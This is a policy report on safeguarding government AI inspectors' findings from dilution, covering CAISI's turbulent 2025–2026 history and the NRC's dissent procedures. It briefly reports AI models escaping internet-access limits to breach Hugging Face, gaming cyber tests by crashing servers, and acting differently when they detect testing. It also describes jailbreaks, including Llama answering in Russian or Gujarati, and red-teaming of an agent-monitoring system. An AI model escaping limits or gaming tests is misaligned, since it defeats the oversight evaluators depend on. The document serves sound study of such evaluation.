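# Independent Reporting Lines and Dissent Channels for Government AI Inspectors

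## What do government AI inspectors do, and how can their findings be weakened?

A government AI inspector tests or examines a frontier model, or the company that develops it, on a government's behalf. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some inspectors are civil servants; others are on loan from another employer or work under contract. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026, does most of this work. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

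Government AI inspectors work under agency heads and political appointees, whom the elected government chooses and can remove. These superiors can soften, delay or shelve an inspector's report. Governments that inspect other dangerous technologies have faced the same problem and have tried reporting lines that bypass the agency's leadership, formal procedures for dissent, and laws against punishing inspectors. How much any of these would help depends on where in the process a finding is weakened, and therefore on how inspectors work.

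### What inspectors examine

Most of the known work is testing models before release. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements for such tests with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so all five of the largest US developers now take part. The tests mainly check whether models can help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the basic method as giving a model questions or scenarios and analysing its responses.

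Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters, so a test of the finished product may measure these safeguards instead of the model's underlying abilities. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing whether the safeguards hold against a determined user is a separate task.

Inspection has more recently extended to what companies do with their models internally. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test got around limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, a private evaluator that is itself moving into embedded evaluation, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In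 *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that evaluators work inside the developer's offices with roughly an employee's access to systems, staff and documents. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, ran the first trial in March 2026, in which one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. On-site inspection is ordinary practice in nuclear power, banking and meat production, but in AI it has so far depended on an invitation from the company.

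### How much access they get

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts access to a model into levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends queries and reads outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model and see what it can then do. More access reduces both false negatives, where evaluators miss a dangerous ability, and false positives, where they overstate the danger.

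Too little testing time can weaken findings just as much. UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, reported having four business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although 20 are often necessary under a voluntary industry standard. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, names CAISI among the evaluators that lack the time and access to test rigorously.

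US inspectors cannot demand more access to models than developers agree to give. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary framework in which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with selected partners. Its provisions on frontier models may not be read as authorising any mandatory licence or preclearance.

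### A finding and a decision

A finding is an inspector's recorded conclusion about a model or developer, together with the evidence. In a hypothetical case, inspectors have ten business days to test an unreleased model whose safeguards the developer has removed. They have it try to break into a simulated company network 50 times, and the scoring program counts 14 successes. The inspectors read the transcripts and see that in two of these runs the model only crashed a server, so they stop counting those two as successes. Their finding is that the model broke in 12 times out of 50, or 24 percent. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 37 percent.

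Inspectors may need to correct a test score because a model exploited a loophole and scored without doing the intended task. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, searched its old test records for such cases. On one internal set of cyber tasks, models had succeeded by crashing the target server in at least 4.8 percent of the records. On two public benchmarks, the detected rates were at most a few tenths of a percent.

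The invented finding doesn't settle whether the model should go on sale. That is a policy decision, which weighs the risk against the model's uses, the public version's safeguards and competitors' upcoming releases. Calling a model "unsafe" can be a technical finding or a policy judgment. If someone with authority has set a threshold in advance, say a 20 percent success rate, then reporting that a model has crossed it is a technical matter (here the honest report would be "probably, on thin evidence", since 20 percent lies inside the range). Without a threshold, an inspector who calls a model unsafe is adding a personal judgment about how much risk is too much. Who sets the threshold therefore matters. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for cyber capabilities and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists'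 *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch errors.

Elected governments are entitled to make the policy decision about how much risk to accept, because voters can remove them but cannot remove an inspector. A rule that let any inspector stop a release would give an unelected official a licensing power. Inspectors can also be wrong about the technical questions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test, and evaluators worry that models increasingly behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The protections discussed here are meant only to ensure that whoever decides receives the inspector's unaltered finding, along with any objections to it.

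### Six points at which a finding can lose its force

Diluting a finding means weakening, delaying, withholding or ignoring it for reasons other than its technical merit. Correcting an error is not dilution. Keeping dangerous detail from people without clearance, or knowingly accepting a risk, is not dilution either, as long as the full finding reaches the people who must decide and stays on the record. Outsiders often can't tell these legitimate acts from dilution.

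With ten days and a small staff, an agency must first choose what to test, and it can reasonably put cyberattacks ahead of some other danger. It weakens the eventual finding if it drops a test because the result might embarrass the developer or the government. Contract terms can also restrict testing. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly signed a licence for an AI product forbidding any "test or review" of it; the clause was removed only in last-minute negotiations. A developer can also withhold information. To address this, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that legislators let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a finding in its own right, so that a developer cannot pass by staying silent.

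When the inspectors in the hypothetical case draft their findings, colleagues should press them to add the margin of error and to mention that the simulated network had no human defenders. Both changes make the claim weaker and more accurate. If an editor instead changed the finding to "the model showed limited capability under artificial conditions", each word would be defensible, but readers could no longer tell that the model broke into the network about one time in four. A fair edit keeps the number and the test conditions so that readers can judge the result themselves.

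During clearance, superiors decide whether to approve the document. They may have to remove a company's trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues propose a rule for private evaluators doing embedded assessments that would also suit a government agency. Under it, the developer may redact sensitive material within narrow limits, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and tells readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions. Delay is harder to police. A superior's request for fifty more runs is a request for better evidence, but it may also block the finding if access to the model ends in three days. Only the superior's reasons, written down at the time, would show whether the aim was to improve the evidence or block the finding.

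Even after a report is cleared, its findings can be weakened in the summary that reaches the person who decides. Officials need summaries, so an aide can reasonably leave out the methods, but leaving out the 24 percent dilutes the finding even if the full report remains unaltered on file. The inspectors' reporting line also matters. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be altered or muted as a result, while others reply that a shorter path to the president could give the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. The arrangement could have both effects.

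Publication also raises security concerns, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers do the same. The government can instead publish a summary, or state only that a test took place. Secrecy is easier to justify for methods than for results that no attacker could use, and it is hardest to justify for the rules of the process. Yet CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

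The last point at which a finding can be diluted is when an official decides how to act on it. Officials dilute a finding if they ignore it, or call it weak to avoid defending their decision. But an official who reads the finding, accepts that it is sound and still lets the release go ahead has made a policy decision, perhaps a bad one. In the United States, the official may have little to decide because, without a licensing requirement, the developer chooses whether to release the model. The government can then only persuade, warn and control its own use of the model.

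### Where the pressure comes from

Industry is the familiar source of influence over inspectors' findings. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a 2006 review by Ernesto Dal Bó that defined regulatory capture as "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". AI regulation is prone to capture because the technology moves fast, the firms know far more than their overseers, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Capture doesn't require bribery. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulators find it hard not to defer to the expertise of the firms they regulate. For example, if a developer's engineers say the simulated network in an inspector's test is unrealistic, they may be right, but the agency may have nobody who can tell.

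Political priorities can produce the same result without any lobbying. A government that has promised to lead the world in AI has reason to dislike a finding that would slow a release. Disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts of interest, but political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* acknowledges. Political pressure can also work against the developer. Tom's Hardware reported that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. A government in that kind of dispute might welcome a finding harsher than the evidence supports.

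An agency's wish to keep its access to developers' models can also weaken its findings. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of company products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR is private, but an agency that tests by voluntary agreement has a similar incentive, because a developer who dislikes one report can offer less time for the next. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), nobody in Britain is required to tell Parliament when a developer refuses access before release. There is also a case for working closely with companies. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) raises the worry about capture, but observes that institutes which leave regulation to other agencies are better placed to collaborate with companies. The incentive probably does most harm when inspectors set the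 scope of a test and draft the report, because they can give way without an order from anyone and without leaving a trace.

### What the protections can reach

A reporting line that bypasses an agency's leadership lets inspectors take a finding to the legislature or to an inspector general. An inspector general's office is a watchdog inside a US agency that audits and investigates the agency and reports to both its head and Congress, but it does not test AI models. A dissent channel is a formal procedure through which staff record disagreement with their agency's position and receive a reasoned answer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, runs one. In principle, reporting lines and dissent channels differ in their reach.

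| Point | Reporting line past the leadership | Dissent channel |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Late: an inspector general can ask why the agency left out a test | Yes, if staff may challenge a test plan |
| Drafting | Late: an investigator can compare the drafts | Yes: staff can refuse on the record to sign off a draft |
| Clearance | Yes, if the report may leave without the superior's review | Yes: the agency must answer the objection |
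| Delivery | Yes: the finding gains a reader outside the chain of command | Partly: the objection may reach senior officials, but stays inside the agency |
| Publication | Partly: legislators can press for release or publish what is not secret | Only if the agency publishes dissents |
| Action | Indirectly, through hearings, budgets and new law | Only where the agency itself makes the decision |

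Legal protection from reprisal shields an inspector from dismissal, demotion, loss of clearance or other punishment, but it does not send the inspector's report to anyone else. It can help at any of the six points where findings can be weakened, provided the law covers both what the inspector reported and who received it. Without this protection, an inspector may have to risk their job to use an independent reporting line or a dissent channel.

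## What has happened to the US government's AI inspectors since 2025?

The second Trump administration kept the small model-testing unit it inherited at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards laboratory within the Commerce Department. NIST (2025) said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to turn the unit, then called the US AI Safety Institute, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would remain part of NIST and serve as industry's main government contact for testing. Describing CAISI's job at an awards ceremony that May, Lutnick said that people wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" and added, "we're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

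CAISI was responsible for checking models but had no power to act on the results. In 2026, officials outside the unit removed one of its directors, restricted what it could publish and, by one account, asked its staff to report to the White House. Much of this comes only from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists.

### The red-teaming study that NIST did not publish

The earliest reported case began before the change of government. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to make several AI systems misbehave, an exercise known as red-teaming. NIST ran it with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The targets included Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's avatar generator, and the researchers used NIST's own list of AI risks as a guide. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama, for instance,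 would give information about joining terrorist groups if someone asked in Russian or Gujarati. They also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use.

NIST never released the finished report. Several unnamed people told WIRED that officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. If so, the officials were guessing what their next superiors would want, and the new administration didn't have to order anything. A former NIST staff member said releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

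One participant suspected that the report was not published because of its links to diversity policy. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lends this some support. It called for the same kind of red-teaming, so the method was evidently acceptable, but it also directed NIST to remove "misinformation" and "diversity, equity, and inclusion" from the risk framework that the researchers had used. The evidence for any motive is anonymous and second-hand, and the only firm fact is that the government completed a study of AI vulnerabilities and did not publish it.

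### April to June 2026: the director, the announcement and the reports

In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models. Several outlets reported the removal, but none gave an official reason. The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, wrote that some officials blamed the feud with Anthropic. The Journal does not quote anyone in the White House citing a conflict of interest, though a government could reasonably hesitate to let a developer's recent employee run the office that tests its models and those of its competitors.

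In May, CAISI announced its new testing agreements, but the notice disappeared from the website the same month. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed it without explanation. The Journal's unnamed sources said White House officials gave the instruction because they wanted the notice down while they completed an executive order. Neither article reports that the agreements were cancelled.

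President Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It requires the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A national-security memo the White House published the same week also left CAISI out of its section on AI threats.

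On 9 June the Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. Its sources, again people "familiar with the matter", said CAISI was still testing models and working with other agencies. In her quoted reply, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston praised Cairncross and called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort", but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

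The unit still published some assessments after the halt. Its official web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. In July CAISI and UK AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The Associated Press (AP) therefore overstated the halt when it reported in November that the unit "has stopped publishing its research". None of the reports gives the wording of the instruction, which may have covered only American models, or officials may have approved exceptions one at a time.

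### The decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

Three days after the Journal's report, the government showed how quickly it could restrict a model. On 12 June the Commerce Department used a rarely invoked export-control power to order Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. Five Democratic senators set out this chronology in an August letter to the administration (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

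CAISI seems to have had little to do with the decision, which the Commerce Department formally made. According to Transformer, CAISI had apparently tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on the model's capabilities. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and former White House AI adviser David Sacks. It also cites a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the first discussions, which does not include Fall. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

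Influence is hard to observe from outside, and an unrecorded conversation with Fall could have changed somebody's mind. According to the senators' letter, the government cited an undisclosed security concern and later described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. CAISI's results are not public. Officials may have overreacted to a danger that the inspectors thought was small, or lifted the controls too soon when the inspectors thought it was serious. The results may also have supported both imposing the controls and lifting them.

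Transformer reports another sign of CAISI's weak position: the technical reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published with these models credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is only a rough measure, because CAISI may have given the companies its findings in confidence. CAISI is also much smaller than UK AISI. Congress appropriates $10 million a year for CAISI, but Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. By that count, UK AISI has almost six times as much money. It also has more than three times the staff.

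Congress has also not written CAISI's duties into law, although pending bills would, so a commerce secretary can rename the unit or change its mission without a vote. No official has to read its findings before deciding what to do about a model.

### A second departure and three letters from Congress

Fall resigned as head of CAISI after about three months. The resignation was confirmed on Monday 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and nobody gave a reason for it (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). Arvind Raman became acting head of CAISI while remaining director of NIST.

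On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. In the letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he endorsed the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise. He asked only that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's public reports on security holes in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products, and that open findings help other researchers build better tests.

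The five senators wrote on 3 August, and their main complaint was unpredictability. They asked which agencies and officials judge a model's risk, which decide how to respond, and what part CAISI plays. They also asked how the administration keeps a record when it tells a developer, formally or informally, to modify a model. Without such a record, nobody could later compare the inspectors' findings with what officials demanded of the company.

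Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, was more direct. In a letter of 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he asked Lutnick to justify the removal of Burns and Fall, the withdrawal of the testing agreements from the website and the block on reports. The letter first says that Fall resigned but later, citing public reporting, says that the White House "abruptly ousted" him. The two articles on CAISI cited there, from the Journal and Transformer, predate Fall's departure, so they can't support the later claim.

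Khanna also wrote, citing press reports, that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included results on censorship and Communist Party talking points. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study Chinese models for both and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna asked whether it would test for them in future. The letter does not establish whether inspectors had stopped running the tests, which could have an innocent explanation such as a staff shortage, or had run them and withheld the results.

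Khanna asked for an answer by 1 September, and the five senators had asked for one within 30 days. AP's November article mentions Congress's questions about the missing reports but doesn't mention a reply. The White House did not respond to AP's specific questions about the unit.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the informal reporting line

In September Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on the technology. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology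 officer and the director of the federal personnel office. The Force was to report to Trump and Wiles. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members.

Trump gave the Force the tasks of keeping America ahead in the technology and coordinating the government's dealings with companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. The published description doesn't mention testing models or reviewing inspectors' findings. A Justice Department memo of 13 October set up a task force whose duties include being the department's main contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told AP that appointing Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief treats model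 safety as a national-security matter, to be handled in secret and at the executive's discretion.

CAISSI could still publish guidance when it worked jointly with the security agencies. On 16 October, it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. These include notifying the government of such incidents and sharing information about them publicly. The document gives developers general advice and reports no findings about any particular model.

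*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, published by AP on 8 November, is the source of the claim that CAISSI staff now have an informal reporting line. The headline overstates the evidence, because the two former officials, who knew of "ongoing conversations", described only a recent request to report. AP does not name the office or the person who asked, describe what staff were supposed to report, or say whether they had started. The officials wanted anonymity to protect current employees from repercussions, which suggests that they, at least, thought reprisal was a real possibility.

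AP calls CAISSI "an independent division of the Commerce Department", but its formal chain of command gives it no independence. The formal and informal lines now look like this:

| Line | Path | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Inspectors → CAISSI director → NIST director → commerce secretary → president | Official descriptions of the unit's place in NIST and Commerce |
| Informal reporting | Inspectors → unnamed White House office | Two anonymous former officials, in AP |
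| Instructions from outside the formal chain | National cyber director and other administration officials → CAISI | Unnamed sources, in Hindustan Times |

Raman now holds the first two posts above the inspectors, so an inspector who thinks he has softened a finding as acting director would find him at the next level up too. Above him are Lutnick, a political appointee, and the president.

### The case for closer control

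The administration has published no full defence of these changes, but its officials' positions and the order itself suggest one. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, which strengthened the security argument against publishing detailed assessments. Bessent and Cairncross had argued for giving security more weight in testing. The NSA knows more than a small civilian unit about how foreign governments attack networks. A short pause in publication while agencies agree on what is safe to release would be a sensible precaution.

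Coordination is also needed. In June a developer might have had to deal with the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the national cyber director and the White House chief of staff over a single model. Even the five senators who criticised the administration wanted a more orderly process. A single body that collected every agency's findings could provide one.

These arguments justify some of the measures better than others. Secrecy can protect the details of an attack method, but the May announcement mainly named companies that had agreed to testing. Results on whether a Chinese chatbot repeats party propaganda also wouldn't help anyone break into a network. The Journal's sources linked the halt to carrying out the June order, and the White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August. Yet in November, AP still described publication as stopped. Other parts of the order may have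 remained unfinished, but the halt looks less like a transitional measure the longer it lasts.

Closeness to the White House could also help the inspectors. In June CAISI apparently had test results while people with better access to the president shaped the decision. A direct line might have put the results in front of those people. Britain offers modest support for the idea that closeness brings prominence. Transformer notes that UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and that the institute appears to have more influence across government than CAISI. But Leung's post is publicly known, while the office in AP's account has no public name, and an informal report may leave no document to compare later with the inspectors' original finding. Some also hope for more money, but in November AP still gave CAISI's annual allocation as $10 million.

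### Has anyone rewritten a finding?

None of these accounts describes a superior changing a technical result, such as a success rate or a judgment about what a model could do. AP reports only a fear that this could happen. The best-supported charge against the administration is that it controlled who led the unit and what the public could read. The evidence on the reporting line comes from a single article with two anonymous sources.

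An outsider can detect a rewritten finding only by comparing the inspectors' draft with the final version, and for American models since June there is usually no public version to compare. Inspectors who saw a result altered would have to disclose it themselves, at some risk to their jobs. Officials who wanted to keep a finding from the public could also withhold the report, and would then have no need to rewrite it. Government officials still receive CAISSI's results, but the press reports don't describe any of the summaries that reach them.

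## How does the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handle an expert's dissent?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants. Like government AI inspectors, its experts write technical judgments that managers must approve before the agency issues them. NRC staff who disagree with a judgment can object in writing, and a manager must consider the objection.

Employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can dissent in three ways. Under the open door policy, an employee can take any work problem to any manager. An employee who objects to a draft can formally refuse to sign it off, which the NRC calls non-concurrence. A differing professional opinion (DPO) challenges a position the agency has already adopted. The detailed rules are in two management directives, NRC (2020) for non-concurrence and NRC (2023) for DPOs. In March 2026 the agency revised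 both procedures to make them faster.

### The open door

The NRC expects employees to discuss a disagreement with their supervisor before they file anything, and both formal procedures normally require it. These informal talks have no deadline, and nobody has to keep a record of them.

An employee whose supervisor is the problem can use the NRC's open door policy to go to someone else. In a 2014 blog post, the NRC said staff could ask to meet any manager, including the chairman and the other commissioners. The policy covers more subjects than the formal procedures because the complaint can concern any part of the employee's work.

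Talking to a manager is probably the quickest way to correct an honest mistake, but it gives little protection against a manager who doesn't want to correct one. The manager can listen and do nothing, and an investigator may later find no evidence that the conversation took place.

### Non-concurrence: refusing to sign a draft

Before the NRC issues a document, it sends the draft to the staff responsible for its contents. They sign to confirm that the technical content in their area is accurate and the overall approach is appropriate. A staff member who refuses to sign can have the refusal recorded as a non-concurrence.

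An employee can use the procedure if they wrote the draft, are listed as a signatory, or were assigned to contribute to it or review it. Other employees can ask to use it, but managers may refuse. Contractors, commissioners and staff in policy-making appointments can't use it. Nobody can file until the draft formally enters circulation.

Three people fill in the form in turn. The employee identifies the document and explains the objection, its possible effect on the agency's mission, and what the document should say or do instead. The employee also ticks boxes to request a written evaluation and to ask managers to consider publishing the form. The differing views program manager, who runs the dissent procedures, then checks that the employee is eligible. If the program manager turns the employee away, the employee gets a written explanation and can appeal to the head of the Office of Enforcement,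 which oversees the program.

The form then goes to the employee's immediate supervisor, who must read and sign it. A supervisor who agrees with the objection can join the refusal.

An approver, normally the senior executive directly above the official who will sign the document, answers the dissent. The approver picks a coordinator, who agrees with the employee on a summary of the issues and consults the others involved. If the employee asked for a written evaluation, the coordinator records what the agency changed and why. If it changed nothing, the form must give the reason. Under the directive, the form should include enough detail for an independent reader to follow the decision.

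The draft then goes back to everyone on the sign-off list with the completed form attached, and colleagues who have already signed can withdraw their signatures. This step would have helped the AI inspectors in the earlier hypothetical case, whose editor replaced a 24 percent success rate with "limited capability". One of them could have refused to sign and put the original number on the form, where everyone else on the list would have seen it.

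A non-concurrence delays the document because the signing official normally has to wait until the approver has signed the answer to it. Managers may not blame the employee for the delay. In rare cases the official can sign sooner, after consulting the head of the Office of Enforcement. Once the answer is complete, the official can sign over the employee's objection, and the employee must still carry out any work that follows from the decision.

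The procedure therefore produces a written record and, on request, a reasoned answer. The approver belongs to the same line of management as the official who wants to issue the document, so the procedure does not provide an independent reviewer.

The final document may not show that anyone objected. If an employee objects but is then persuaded to sign, the document does not record the objection, although the NRC keeps the form. Employees can also ask to be taken off the sign-off list. The NRC then deletes their entry and does not have to respond formally. A supervisor must still tell the signing official about the disagreement, and is not allowed to remove people from the list to stop them from filing.

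Managers decide whether to publish the form, even if the employee wants it public, but members of the public can request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Within the agency, the form must accompany a contested document when an office sends it to the executive director for operations, the NRC's top staff official, or when the executive director sends it to the commissioners. The official who signs the document may leave the objection out of the text but must still attach the form.

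### Differing professional opinions

A differing professional opinion (DPO) challenges a position that the agency has set down in a signed and dated document. An employee whose non-concurrence is rejected can raise the same concerns in a DPO after the document is issued.

Contractors and subcontractors can file DPOs but can't appeal. The NRC can add money to a contract to pay for preparing a DPO. An AI testing unit that copied both the DPO and non-concurrence procedures would give inspectors on contract a way to challenge a final report but no formal way to refuse to sign the draft. As with non-concurrence, commissioners, policy-making appointees, and lawyers representing the NRC in a case on the same issue can't file.

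The dissenting expert fills out a form describing the existing position, the disagreement, its importance for safety and what might happen if the agency does not change course. The form also asks for alternatives and the names of possible reviewers. Someone who wants confidentiality can have a manager file for them, but the program doesn't accept anonymous submissions.

The 2023 directive set a goal of 135 business days, a little over six months, from filing to decision. An appeal could take another 77. The March 2026 revision shortened these goals sharply, but the NRC's earlier timetable shows how the full procedure works:

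| Step | Who acts | Goal in business days (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Program manager and head of the Office of Enforcement | 10 |
| Rapid resolution, if tried | Program manager, author and decision-maker | 10 |
| Choosing a panel | Program manager, head of the Office of Enforcement, decision-maker and author | 10 |
| Panel's report | Normally three experts | 75 |
| Decision | Head of the office or region responsible for the position, or a deputy | 30 |
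| Appeal, for employees only | Executive director for operations or the commissioners | 77 |

At the screening stage, the program manager rejects issues outside the NRC's authority and repeats of old disputes without significant new information. Allegations of misconduct go to the inspector general. The program manager also rejects challenges to positions that the agency hasn't yet settled. An unwritten decision to hold back a report could therefore fall outside both formal procedures, because no draft is circulating and nobody has signed a position to challenge. An employee could still use the open door policy, but it leaves no record.

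Rapid resolution is an attempt to settle the matter before a panel starts work. The NRC introduced it for non-concurrences in 2020 and for DPOs in 2023. The program manager usually brings the author and the decision-maker together, and the case ends if they agree on what to do and the author withdraws the DPO. This can save months when the manager accepts the point. But the NRC keeps the file of a withdrawn DPO for internal use and does not post it on the program's website, and any later review of the issue falls outside the DPO rules. An author who settles therefore depends more on the manager to keep the agreement.

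If the case continues, the panel reviews it. If the author supplied a list, the panel normally includes one person from it. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from a different office from the one that must decide, and may never be the author's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. No member should have authority over the author and, as far as possible, none should have helped form the disputed position. The executive director for operations can approve exceptions to these rules.

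The panel meets the dissenter, and they agree on a written summary of the issues. It can interview staff, examine records and seek help from outside experts, such as scientists at a national laboratory. It should not consider the dissenter's motives or qualifications in its review. Its report goes to both the dissenter and the decision-maker.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, objects to the panel's make-up in *NRC’s Decision Making*. It points out that an author who nominates only one of at least three members can never have a sympathetic majority. But a panel with a majority of the author's nominees would have the opposite bias. The decision-maker's role in choosing the panel seems a bigger weakness, since that person usually heads the office whose position is being challenged.

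The same person then decides the case, and the panel's recommendations aren't binding. The decision-maker must send the author a written decision with reasons, again in enough detail for an independent reader. A dissatisfied employee can appeal, normally within 15 business days, and should identify technical flaws in the decision. Most appeals go to the executive director for operations, while the commissioners hear those from offices that report directly to them. Neither has to appoint a new panel, and their decision is final within the program.

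The directive does not automatically suspend the disputed position during the review. If the DPO seems to raise an immediate danger to the public, the program manager alerts senior officials, who decide whether to act at once. If suspension were automatic, any employee could block a licence for nine or ten months by filing a form. The drawback is that a correct warning may await review while a plant keeps running.

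The decision-maker also makes the final decision on which parts of the case file to publish, after the author has said whether they want it published. The NRC posts summaries of public cases in a weekly report and sends summaries of non-public cases to the commissioners' assistants. It keeps case files for 30 years. In the 2014 blog post, the NRC said it had compared itself with other agencies and found no others that published summaries of such decisions.

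### Michael Peck and the Diablo Canyon plant

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor nuclear plant that Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) runs on the California coast. In 2008, the discovery of the Shoreline fault near the plant reopened the question of how strong an earthquake it could withstand.

PG&E sent the NRC a new study of the local geology in 2011. According to the NRC's *Differing Professional Opinion*, the text of Peck's dissent, the study found that three nearby faults could shake the ground much harder than the plant's "safe shutdown earthquake". Engineers use this earthquake as a design standard for the equipment needed to shut the reactors down safely. Peck argued that the NRC was not enforcing its own rules or the plant's licence in response to the study.

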